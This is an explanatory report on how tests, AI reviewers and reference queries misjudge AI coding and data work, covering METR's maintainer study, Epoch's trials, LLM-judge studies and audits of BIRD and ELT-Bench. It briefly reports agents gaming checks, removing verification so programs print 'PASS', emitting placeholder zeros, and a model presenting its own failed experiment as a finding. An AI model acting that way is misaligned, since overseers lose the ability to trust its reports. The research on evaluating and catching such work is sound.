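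METR's correction assumes that maintainers reject 32% of the patches that should be merged and accept none that should not. But human reviewers miss bugs. Maintainers accepted 39.5% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, from which METR's method estimates that 58% were good enough to merge. If maintainers accepted 10% of the patches that should not be merged, the estimate would be (0.395 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 51%. The method also assumes that maintainers are as strict with good AI patches as with good human ones.

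The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A gap remains across the whole range, but the estimate of 24.2 points is less precise than it appears.

The gap also differed between projects. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is hard to tell whether pytest's larger gap came from weaker tests or a more demanding maintainer.

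METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate.

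The maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores as newer models came out. METR considers the evidence for this weak. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field when they were released.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted most rejections into three groups, and a better test suite would help with some much more than others.

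In the most serious group, the patch did not fix the issue or contained bugs. These faults affect what the code does when it runs, so a test could expose them if someone thought of the right input. Stronger tests like those Yao and colleagues generated could catch many of these patches before a maintainer saw them.

Other patches fixed the issue but broke something else in the project. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch this, so each such rejection points to behaviour that the project's tests did not cover. More tests would help here too, but they can't cover everything, and an agent can break code far from the part it was asked to change.

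The remaining group concerned code quality. For example, a patch might be needlessly long or ignore the project's conventions. A linter, a program that checks code against a list of style rules, can catch some of these problems. But telling whether a new function repeats an existing one, or whether 30 lines could have been five, usually takes semantic judgement, which means reading and understanding the code.

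Newer models failed for different reasons than older ones. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. They accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. Most of Sonnet 4.5's progress would therefore not have shown up in test scores, although Opus 4's would have.

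Many of the rejected patches were nearly ready. When METR counted patches as accepted if a maintainer rated them at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the uncorrected gap narrowed by nearly a third, from 34.9 points to 23.8. Maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written patches but rated them about 90% complete on average, so much of the inconsistency between reviewers seems to concern the final details.

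### One attempt, without a reply

Each agent submitted one patch and never saw the maintainer's comments, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the gap reflects a limit on what the models can do. An agent that duplicated an existing function could probably fix it once someone pointed it out. METR expects that better instructions would also remove many of the quality problems. Its figures measure how often an agent's first submission is good enough, which is what matters to someone who plans to merge patches without reading them.

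The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. METR also used only one benchmark and one harness. It warns that maintainers may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code.

### An earlier comparison on larger tasks

The idea for the study came from a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen were from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the developers' tests, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

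The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches and looked for five kinds of problem. None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
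| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row shows a large difference between patches that passed the tests and patches that didn't, though four patches are too few to say much about the other rows. One task shows why the tests could not have detected more. The agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji made of several codes. The developers' 26 tests run the function on emoji and on text in several scripts, so a version with no documentation could pass all of them.

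None of the patches in this study was acceptable, while maintainers accepted about 40% of the test-passing patches in the later one. The two studies used very different tasks and standards. The human solutions in this study averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later one, and METR counted the missing tests against the agent. The researchers also reviewed the patches themselves, knew that an AI had written them and had no human patches for comparison. The later study fixed these three weaknesses in the review.

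### Newer models on a research group's own work

Epoch AI has tried a similar check on recent models, using tasks from its own work instead of software patches. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

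In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The unmet requirements may also include the hardest ones.

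In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check for a completed analysis could have passed this work, because the experiment ran and produced numbers, but a reader who understood the experiment could see that the conclusion was wrong.

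Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the average score low, so the 65% applies only to the work that remains difficult.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks.

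These results come from one organisation's tasks and don't show how many of today's AI-written patches a maintainer would merge. They do suggest that the gap between benchmark scores and acceptable work persists in models newer than those in METR's study.

### What a review costs

Every patch that humans review takes skilled people's time. METR paid its maintainers by the hour and recorded how long each review took, but did not publish an average. Its August study estimated that the 15 patches would have needed about 42 minutes of human work each to become mergeable. The four that had passed the tests would have needed 26 minutes on average, and at least 15 minutes each. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

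A developer who would need 78 minutes to do such a task from scratch could save 52 minutes by repairing a patch that passes the tests. The other 11 patches would have needed about 48 minutes of repair each, saving only about 30 minutes. Reading the patch and finding out what is wrong with it would reduce either saving. In an earlier randomised trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The time spent checking and repairing its output may partly explain this.

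At the March study's uncorrected acceptance rates, a maintainer who read every attempt by the five models would review about 4.4 patches for each one accepted. If the tests filtered out failures first, this would fall to about 2.5. For the human-written patches, it was about 1.5. Tests that pass many bad patches can therefore still save a reviewer a lot of work, as long as they seldom reject good ones.

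Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week for reviews and each takes 15 minutes. The maintainer can then review 20 agent-written patches that passed the tests, and would accept about eight. If agents submit 60 such patches a week, the maintainer still accepts about eight, and the queue grows by 40 a week. To merge more, the project needs better patches, quicker reviews or more reviewers. The port of Bun was an extreme case, with far more new code than anyone read.

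More reviewers could also make the decisions more consistent. But if each reviewer independently rejects 32% of good patches, a majority vote among three would triple the work and still reject 24%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because reviewers who share a project's conventions tend to object to the same things. It may take less work to write the conventions down, so that agents can follow them and reviewers can apply them consistently.

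## Model judgement: AI reviewers with and without test results

Maintainers have limited time, so developers increasingly ask one language model to review code that another has written. The reviewing model receives the task description and the patch, and sometimes the agent's summary of its work, a record of its run or test results. It returns a verdict, usually "accept" or "reject" and sometimes "uncertain", and often adds reasons, a confidence score or a proposed fix. It can also act as a critic, sending its findings back to the agent for repair.

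A test checks only the behaviour written into it, but a model can apply a standard stated in ordinary language. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), agents repaired crashes in the Linux kernel, and the test repeated the steps that had caused each crash. Some patches stopped the crash, and so passed the test, by changing a variable to a valid value when the code should have returned an error. A model's judgements of the patches matched earlier manual comparisons about 90% of the time.

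An AI reviewer can also apply a different standard from the benchmark's. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), GPT-6 Sol judged conversations in which two older models worked as customer-service agents for a shop. The shop's policy forbids an agent to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The benchmark checks only the final state of the database, and by that measure Claude was 9 points ahead. GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, and nearly a third of its reasons for rejecting Claude conversations that had passed the benchmark's check cited the rule. Whether it is an error to reject a conversation for breaking the rule depends on how much the shop cares about the rule.

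### Patches that look right

In Li's main experiment, three models judged patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models saw only the issue and the patch, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the hidden tests. The table gives the median over the 35 agents.

| Judge | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
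| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

At these rates, acceptance by GPT-6 Sol multiplies the odds that a patch is right by only about 1.9. If half of an agent's patches are right, about 66% of the patches GPT-6 Sol accepts are right, compared with about 57% for each of the other two judges.

Some of the apparent false acceptances may come from faulty tests. Li gave the maintainers' fix and the tests to another model, GPT-5.5, which disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the average false acceptance rates by only two to four points, though the adjustment relies on another model's opinion.

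On the same tasks, the judges also accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents more often than those from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. Iyengar found a similar pattern with HumanEval's tests.

Models do much better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models compared short Python and Java programs with their written requirements. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. One likely reason is that the models could see the whole program, while a patch to a large project shows only the changed lines.

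Earlier results on short programs were far worse. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models rejected an average of 41.9% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain and fix any fault. The newer models Farrag tested rejected 14.9% and 20.3% of the same programs under the same scoring. Farrag then found real defects in 79 programs that an initial audit had judged correct. With corrected labels, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. Asking for an explanation and a fix still causes some extra false alarms, but in 93.1% of the reviews that correctly rejected a buggy program, the proposed fix passed the tests.

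Letting an AI reviewer run code does not guarantee a better review. Farrag also tried a coding agent that could run Python. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested whether the alleged fault was real. The agent accepted no buggy programs, but it rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

Claims about the work can sway a judge even after it has inspected the result. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed an agent had moved all 21 files as asked. When the prompt added that an expert had found the agent unsuccessful, the judge again confirmed that the files had been moved but scored the run at 45%. An agent's own account seems to influence judges less. Li showed judges the agent's closing message and found no clear change in how often they accepted failed patches.

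### The same patches with different evidence

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how different evidence affects weaker models' reviews of a stronger agent's patches. It calls a disputed requirement "groundable" if an independent check, such as a test, can settle whether the patch meets it.

The main set contains 154 submissions by GPT-5.4 to SWE-bench tasks, and 101 of them failed the official tests. Of the failures, 76 left out some required behaviour, 9 broke something else and 16 contained no code change.

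One of the omissions comes from Django, where the task was to make a database filter called `isnull` accept only `True` and `False`. The patch raises an error if the value is not in `(True, False)`. Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still gets through, although the check looks right.

Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, voted five times on each patch. It voted to accept this one all five times when it saw only the issue and the patch. In another condition it also received organised but unverified notes, which sorted the changes, matched them to the requirements and listed possible problems. These notes happened to mention that the check could behave surprisingly for 0 and 1, and it voted to reject all five times. It also rejected the patch when it received the official test results.

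AI reviewers that saw only the patch accepted much of the faulty work. On the 32 submissions that Guo and colleagues used to design the study, Llama accepted all nine omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the faulty work. False rejections were close to zero. In two other sets, Llama accepted 64 of 137 submissions that contained no code change.

The next table covers the other 122 submissions in the main set, of which 90 were faulty and 32 correct. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

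| Reviewer | Size | Faulty rejected, with notes | Correct rejected, with notes | Faulty rejected, with test results | Correct rejected, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 billion | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
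| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The reviewers either accepted the remaining faulty patches or called them uncertain, so the false acceptance rate with notes was at most 30% for Llama and 72% for Qwen3. With test results, it was at most 10% for every reviewer.

The notes made reviewers more likely to reject patches, but not much better at telling correct patches from faulty ones. Llama rejected correct patches slightly more often than faulty ones. GPT-OSS had the widest gap, and it rejected faulty patches only 10 points more often than correct ones. Larger models were not consistently better.

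The notes can mislead reviewers. For example, the notes on a correct patch to a PHP code formatter included a warning, partly because the patch changed a test file, although developers normally add tests when they fix a bug. Three AI reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of 61 correct patches from two other sets when given notes, but 49, 61 and 61 when given test results.

A specific and correct hint works much better than ordinary notes. Guo and colleagues made 15 artificial cases by removing one branch from a correct patch. Llama rejected 7% of them when given ordinary notes and all of them when the notes named the missing branch.

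A perfect score with test results required only accepting every patch that passed and rejecting every patch that failed, because the official tests also determined which patches counted as correct. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same. This condition therefore shows whether a model can read and follow a decisive result, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen often could not. In 173 of the 198 false rejections that the researchers examined from later reruns with both Qwen-2.5 models, the model contradicted the evidence it cited, for example by saying that the tests had failed while quoting the line that reported a pass. Guo and colleagues recommend letting software act directly on decisive test results and asking a model only about the remaining cases.

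### A generated test that passed a faulty patch

For a new bug there are no official tests, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one from the issue and the patch. They kept a test only if it failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing. In another Django task, numbered 12308, the generated test met this condition but still passed a faulty patch:

| Version of the code | Generated test | Official tests |
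|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | Fails | Fail |
| With the agent's patch | Passes | Fail |
| With the reference patch | Passes | Pass |

The generated test was relevant, because it failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch. But it covered only part of the required behaviour, and the agent's patch was wrong in another part. The `isnull` task shows how this could happen. A test that tries the text "yes" would fail on the old code if that code accepted it, and would pass after the patch, even though the number 1 would still be accepted. Generated tests can also be too strict, and in a third Django task even the reference patch failed one.

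Guo and colleagues built these tests into a review process that needs no official tests. It first rejects submissions with no code change and patches that cause certain errors detectable without running the code. It then runs the generated test, if there is a usable one, and passes unresolved cases to Llama. On 121 submissions, the process rejected 76% of the faulty ones but also 66% of the correct ones. Llama reviewed 85 of the 121 and made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

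Passing a generated test added almost no information about whether a patch was correct. Of the patches that passed, 30% were correct, about the same share as among all submissions with a code change. A failure was more useful, since 82% of the patches that failed were faulty, compared with about 70% overall. Both results are based on only about 20 patches in total.

### A second check of 999 translated programs

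Model judgement can be more useful when the automatic check is very weak. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) used agents to translate 30 small scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing code that runs many calculations at once. Three models and two translation systems produced 999 programs to check.

The automatic check required a program to compile, finish without an error code and not print a failure message. About 700 of the 999 programs passed. DeepSeek V4 Flash then reviewed the original program's results and the translated program's output. Its instructions required evidence that the program had done the intended calculation, warned that a printed "PASS" was not enough, and allowed small rounding differences. It rejected 117 of the programs that had passed, which is about 17% of them and 11.7% of all 999.

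| How the program escaped the automatic check | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of a real calculation | 31 | The program only filled its output with zeros |
| Numerical error | 28 | Values in a processed image were off by as much as 255 |
| Verification skipped | 25 | The program printed "PASS" after the agent had removed the comparison |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code fixed a value at 0.3 when the test specified 0.001 |
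| Indexing or memory error | 9 | The program ignored one dimension of the data |
| Random-number error | 4 | The program used one starting value per thread instead of one per element |
| Main calculation did not run | 2 | The reported running time was not a number |
| Other | 6 | – |

Some of these could have been caught without a model. Comparing the numerical results with those of the original programs would probably have exposed the zeros and the large errors. Review by a model is more useful when an agent has removed the program's own verification, because the output may look normal.

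Shen and colleagues report no human review of the judge's verdicts, so some of the 117 programs may be correct, and other wrong programs may have passed both checks. The judge's median confidence was 0.95, but nobody measured whether its confident verdicts were more accurate. The paper also reports that the automatic check had no false rejections, on the grounds that the judge never accepted a program that this check had failed. But the judge was instructed to treat any explicit failure message as decisive, so it had little room to overrule the check.

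DeepSeek V4 Flash had also written about a third of the translations. Of the translations that had passed, it overturned about 24% of its own, 15% of GLM 5.2's and 11% of Kimi K2.7 Code's. These rates give no sign that it favoured its own work, but its translations may have been worse, and there were no independent verdicts to check this.

### When a second model helps

A review adds information when the reviewer notices something the author model missed. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read a draft without running it and returned a final program. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests.

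| Author of the draft | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex with GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had worked, so using a different model was not enough to improve the result. Codex improved its own drafts considerably, which shows that a model does not always repeat its own mistakes. The reviewer's skill relative to the author's seems to matter most. Even with Claude as the reviewer, though, Codex's programs did slightly worse than those Claude wrote alone, and cost about twice as much per task.

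Different models can still find different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The raw output of the Claude reviews no longer exists, which makes the comparison harder to verify.

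Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as each other, as Iyengar's judges did on mathematics problems. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Models may also favour their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that they rated their own SWE-bench patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. In *AgentLens* (2026), two judges disagreed about which of two coding agents was better in 23% of comparisons, and in most of these disagreements each judge preferred the agent from its own family. Half of this bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with. Style may explain part of the preference. When *Style, Not Self* (2026) gave Claude pairs of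 programs in which only one had documentation, it usually chose the documented program, even when other models had written both. After the researchers standardised the code's style, no judge showed a significant preference for its own programs.

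## Reference answers for data tasks: audits of database and pipeline benchmarks

Many benchmarks for data work check answers with a program that only compares results, so style can't sway it as it can an AI reviewer. An agent receives a question in ordinary language and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The program runs the agent's query and a reference query, which a person wrote to answer the same question, on the same database. It accepts the agent's query if the results match.

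This method is quick, and it allows for different ways of writing the same query. But it works only if the reference query is right. In January 2026, researchers who audited two widely used benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, reported errors in more than half of the examples they examined.

### When matching results mislead

BIRD's development set, which researchers use to test their systems, has 1,534 questions. Many come with a hint that explains a term or gives a formula. According to *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), BIRD counts the result of an agent's query as a match if it contains the same rows as the reference result, regardless of their order or how many times each one appears. The values and the order of the columns must match exactly.

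Suppose a shop has this table of orders:

| Order | Customer | Country | Amount in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Spain | 120 |
| 2 | Ana | Spain | 50 |
| 3 | Carla | Spain | 140 |
| 4 | Ben | France | 80 |

An agent answers four questions about it, and the checker gives the wrong verdict each time:

| Question | Reference result | Agent's result | Verdict | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
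| Which customers in Spain placed an order over 100 euros? | Ana; Carla | Ana; Carla | Pass | The agent forgot to limit the query to Spain |
| What is the average order in Spain? | 103.3333 | 103.33 | Fail | The agent rounded the answer |
| Who placed the largest order, and how large was it? | Carla, 140 | 140, Carla | Fail | The agent put the columns in a different order |
| How many customers in Spain have placed an order? | 3 | 2 | Fail | The reference query counts Ana twice |

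The first query is a false acceptance. It passes only because Ben's order happens to be under 100 euros. The other three are false rejections. In the last one, the reference is wrong because it counts Ana twice, and an agent that made the same mistake would have passed.

*Taming SQL Complexity* describes both kinds of mistake, and *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) notes that BIRD tests each query on only one version of its database, which makes lucky matches more likely. Some questions also need a different rule. BIRD's rule accepts the five best-selling products in any order, even if the question asks for them in order. When a question asks for any two papers by an author, the rule rejects every pair except the one in the reference result.

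No algorithm can decide for every pair of queries whether they always return the same result. Klopfenstein and colleagues therefore used a tool that searches for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which two queries return different results. They applied it to ten systems' queries that had passed BIRD's check. For the top system, 207 passing queries gave a different result from the reference query on some other database, which lowered its score from 71.3% to 57.8% and its rank from first to fourth.

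Most of those 207 queries were probably not wrong. The researchers inspected a random sample of 50 and blamed the system's query in 26% of cases and an ambiguous question in 10%. In most of the others, the reference query was wrong, and the system's correct query passed only because BIRD's data did not expose the reference's error. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the system's 1,094 passing queries, or 5%, were wrong but happened to match the reference's results. That estimate excludes wrong queries that share the reference's mistake, since their results would never differ.

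### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) examined 498 questions from Mini-Dev, a smaller version of BIRD's development set, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries. Spider 2.0-Snow's databases are much larger, averaging 812 columns each.

The researchers built a reviewing agent on OpenAI's o3 model. The agent read the question, any hint, the reference query and a description of the database, then ran small queries to test one part of the reference query at a time and reported any errors. Two researchers independently checked each reported error, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The researchers then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty examples that the Arcwise team had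 already found.

One BIRD question about a card game database asks what percentage of cards without power are in French. The database has 31,053 such cards, and 14,892 have a French translation, so the answer is 47.96%. The reference query joins the table of cards to a table of translations and counts the resulting rows. It therefore counts a card several times if the card has translations into several languages, and returns 12.97%.

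In total, 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider examples (62.8%) had errors. Some had more than one kind.

| Kind of error | BIRD examples | Spider examples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | 77 | 37 | The query swaps latitude and longitude |
| The query misinterprets the data or its structure | 152 | 44 | The query includes school districts in a question about schools |
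| The query or hint relies on wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | The hint treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, but it includes kindergarten |
| The question or the required format is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean either of two columns |

These rates depend on what counts as an error. Here, an ambiguous question counts even if its reference answer is one of several reasonable ones. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random questions from BIRD's full development set by hand and judged 34% faulty. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes another hand check of the same set, which led to corrections in 412 examples, or 27%. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 random questions from the set. The difference between 34% and 48% is larger than chance alone would usually produce, so the teams probably applied different standards.

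Even the lowest of these rates is a serious problem for a leaderboard whose top systems are only one to three percentage points apart. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the full development set is faulty. They calculate that nobody can reliably tell the top system from the next 20 at that rate.

### How corrections changed the scores

For the 100 random questions, Jin and Zhu rewrote 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. They also added rows to the databases for six questions, so that wrong queries would no longer return the right answer by luck. One of these questions asks for the slowest driver on the third lap of a Grand Prix, but the database stores lap times as text. A query that sorts the times as text puts "11:00" before "2:00", because 1 comes before 2, and so treats an 11-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one. The original data did not reveal this mistake,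 so the researchers added a driver with a lap time of just over 11 minutes to expose it.

They then ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected questions. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4 | 13 |
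| GenaSQL | 64% | 81% | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14 | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | 15 (tied) | 16 |

The average score for all 16 agents rose from 62.4% to 70.5%. For the average agent, about 16 answers changed from fail to pass and eight from pass to fail.

The changes in rank are less reliable than the changes in score. After correction, eight agents scored between 68% and 71%, and three questions separated seventh place from thirteenth. The corrections also changed some of the questions and hints the agents received, which made parts of the task easier. But CHESS still reached 80% when the researchers corrected only the reference queries, so its gain came mostly from better grading.

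For 12 of the questions that CHESS gained, only the reference query had changed. On 11 of them, CHESS's query for the original version already matched the corrected reference. In five of the 12, the person who wrote the reference had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting, as in the query that counts Ana twice. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake on two questions and lost both after the correction.

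Models can learn such mistakes from flawed training data. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained a model on BIRD's uncorrected training questions. It handled duplicates correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems where this mattered. A benchmark with the same error in its reference queries would mark this model's mistakes as correct and penalise a model that avoided them.

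### From single queries to pipelines

Much of a data engineer's work goes into pipelines, which prepare data for other people to query. A common type is called extract, load, transform, or ELT. The pipeline extracts data from sources such as databases, files and online services, and loads a copy into a central database called a warehouse. Queries then transform the raw tables into new tables, called data models, that are ready for analysis. A shop's data model might have one row per customer, with columns for name, number of orders and largest purchase.

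*ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) is a benchmark of 100 pipelines with 203 data models. It takes 78 of its databases from BIRD and adapts many of BIRD's questions. For example, a question about the director Abbas Kiarostami's highest-rated film became a column with every director's highest-rated film.

The benchmark grades a pipeline in two stages. For extraction and loading, the checker compares the number of rows in each loaded table with the number in the source. This catches an agent that runs a copying job three times and ends up with 300 rows instead of 100, but it does not check the values. For transformation, the checker sorts the agent's data model by a key, such as the customer number, and compares it with the reference column by column. The data model may include extra columns, but it passes only if every column in the reference matches.

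This rule is strict because a data model has about 12 columns on average. An agent with an independent 95% chance of matching each of 12 columns would match all 12 only 54% of the time. A correct data model also fails if even one reference column has wrong values.

In the original study, the coding agent SWE-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet loaded the data correctly in 37% of pipelines and built 1% of the data models. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It loaded the data correctly in 96% of pipelines and built 46 of the 203 data models (22.66%). Systems on BIRD were scoring above 80% by then, so the researchers suspected that ELT-Bench itself caused some of the remaining failures.

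### The audit of 660 mismatched columns

In 81 tasks, the agent had loaded the data and produced tables, but at least one column did not match the reference. Zanoli and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 investigate each of the 660 mismatched columns by trying to write a query that would reproduce the reference values exactly. It succeeded for 630. A data engineer then read all its reports and assigned each mismatch a cause.

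| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's query had faulty logic | 221 | 33.5% |
| The agent joined tables in a way that lost or added rows | 157 | 23.8% |
| The agent made another kind of mistake | 64 | 9.7% |
| The checker rejected an equivalent answer | 156 | 23.6% |
| The column's description was ambiguous | 32 | 4.8% |
| No reasonable query produced the reference values | 30 | 4.5% |

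The benchmark therefore caused 218 of the mismatches, or 33%. Three other people classified a sample of 50 columns and agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

The checker wrongly rejected one column in which the agent had to calculate the growth rate of each country's gross national product. The agent gave Aruba's rate as 0.0441, while the reference had 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. All 178 values differed by a factor of exactly 100, so none matched.

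One description called for the number of matches each football team won in "the 2010 season", which is ambiguous because football seasons often run from one year into the next. The agent chose 2009/2010, but the reference values fit 2010/2011.

The strangest reference column is meant to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website. Its values are correct only if that phrase means a user with a reputation score of exactly 995. Two users had that score, and about 300 others ranked above them, including one with a score of 87,393 whose posts the column does not mark.

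At least one mismatch was the benchmark's fault in 67 of the 81 failed tasks (82.7%). Only 12 of those 67 failed entirely because of the benchmark. In the other 55 the agent had also made mistakes, so it would not have passed all 67 on a perfect benchmark.

The audit may still attribute too many mismatches to the agent. When Claude found a query that reproduced the reference, the audit generally treated the reference values as correct. But a wrong reference can come from an ordinary query, such as one that does not remove duplicates. Claude could reproduce those values too, and the audit would then attribute the mismatch to the agent. The 30 columns are mainly those whose reference values were too strange to reproduce. The audit also covered only columns that did not match, so it could not find errors that the agent and the reference shared.

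### Fixing the checker and removing columns

Zanoli and colleagues rewrote the benchmark's checker to accept equivalent formats, such as "true" for 1 or a percentage for a decimal, and to allow tiny rounding differences. They also removed the 30 columns for which no reasonable query produced the reference values. They kept the ambiguous descriptions because they think an agent should be able to handle unclear requirements.

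They tested each change separately, with the same agent and model:

| Version of the benchmark | Data models passed (of 203) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.66% |
| Checker fixed | 61 | 30.05% |
| 30 columns removed | 50 | 24.63% |
| Both changes | 66 | 32.51% |

Fixing the checker alone let 15 more data models pass, and removing the columns alone let four more pass. Both changes together let 20 more pass, because at least one data model needed both. Most of the gain therefore came from accepting answers that were already right. A second agent, with the same language model but a different harness, went from passing 41 data models to passing 66. It scored slightly below SWE-Agent on the original benchmark and tied with it on the corrected one.

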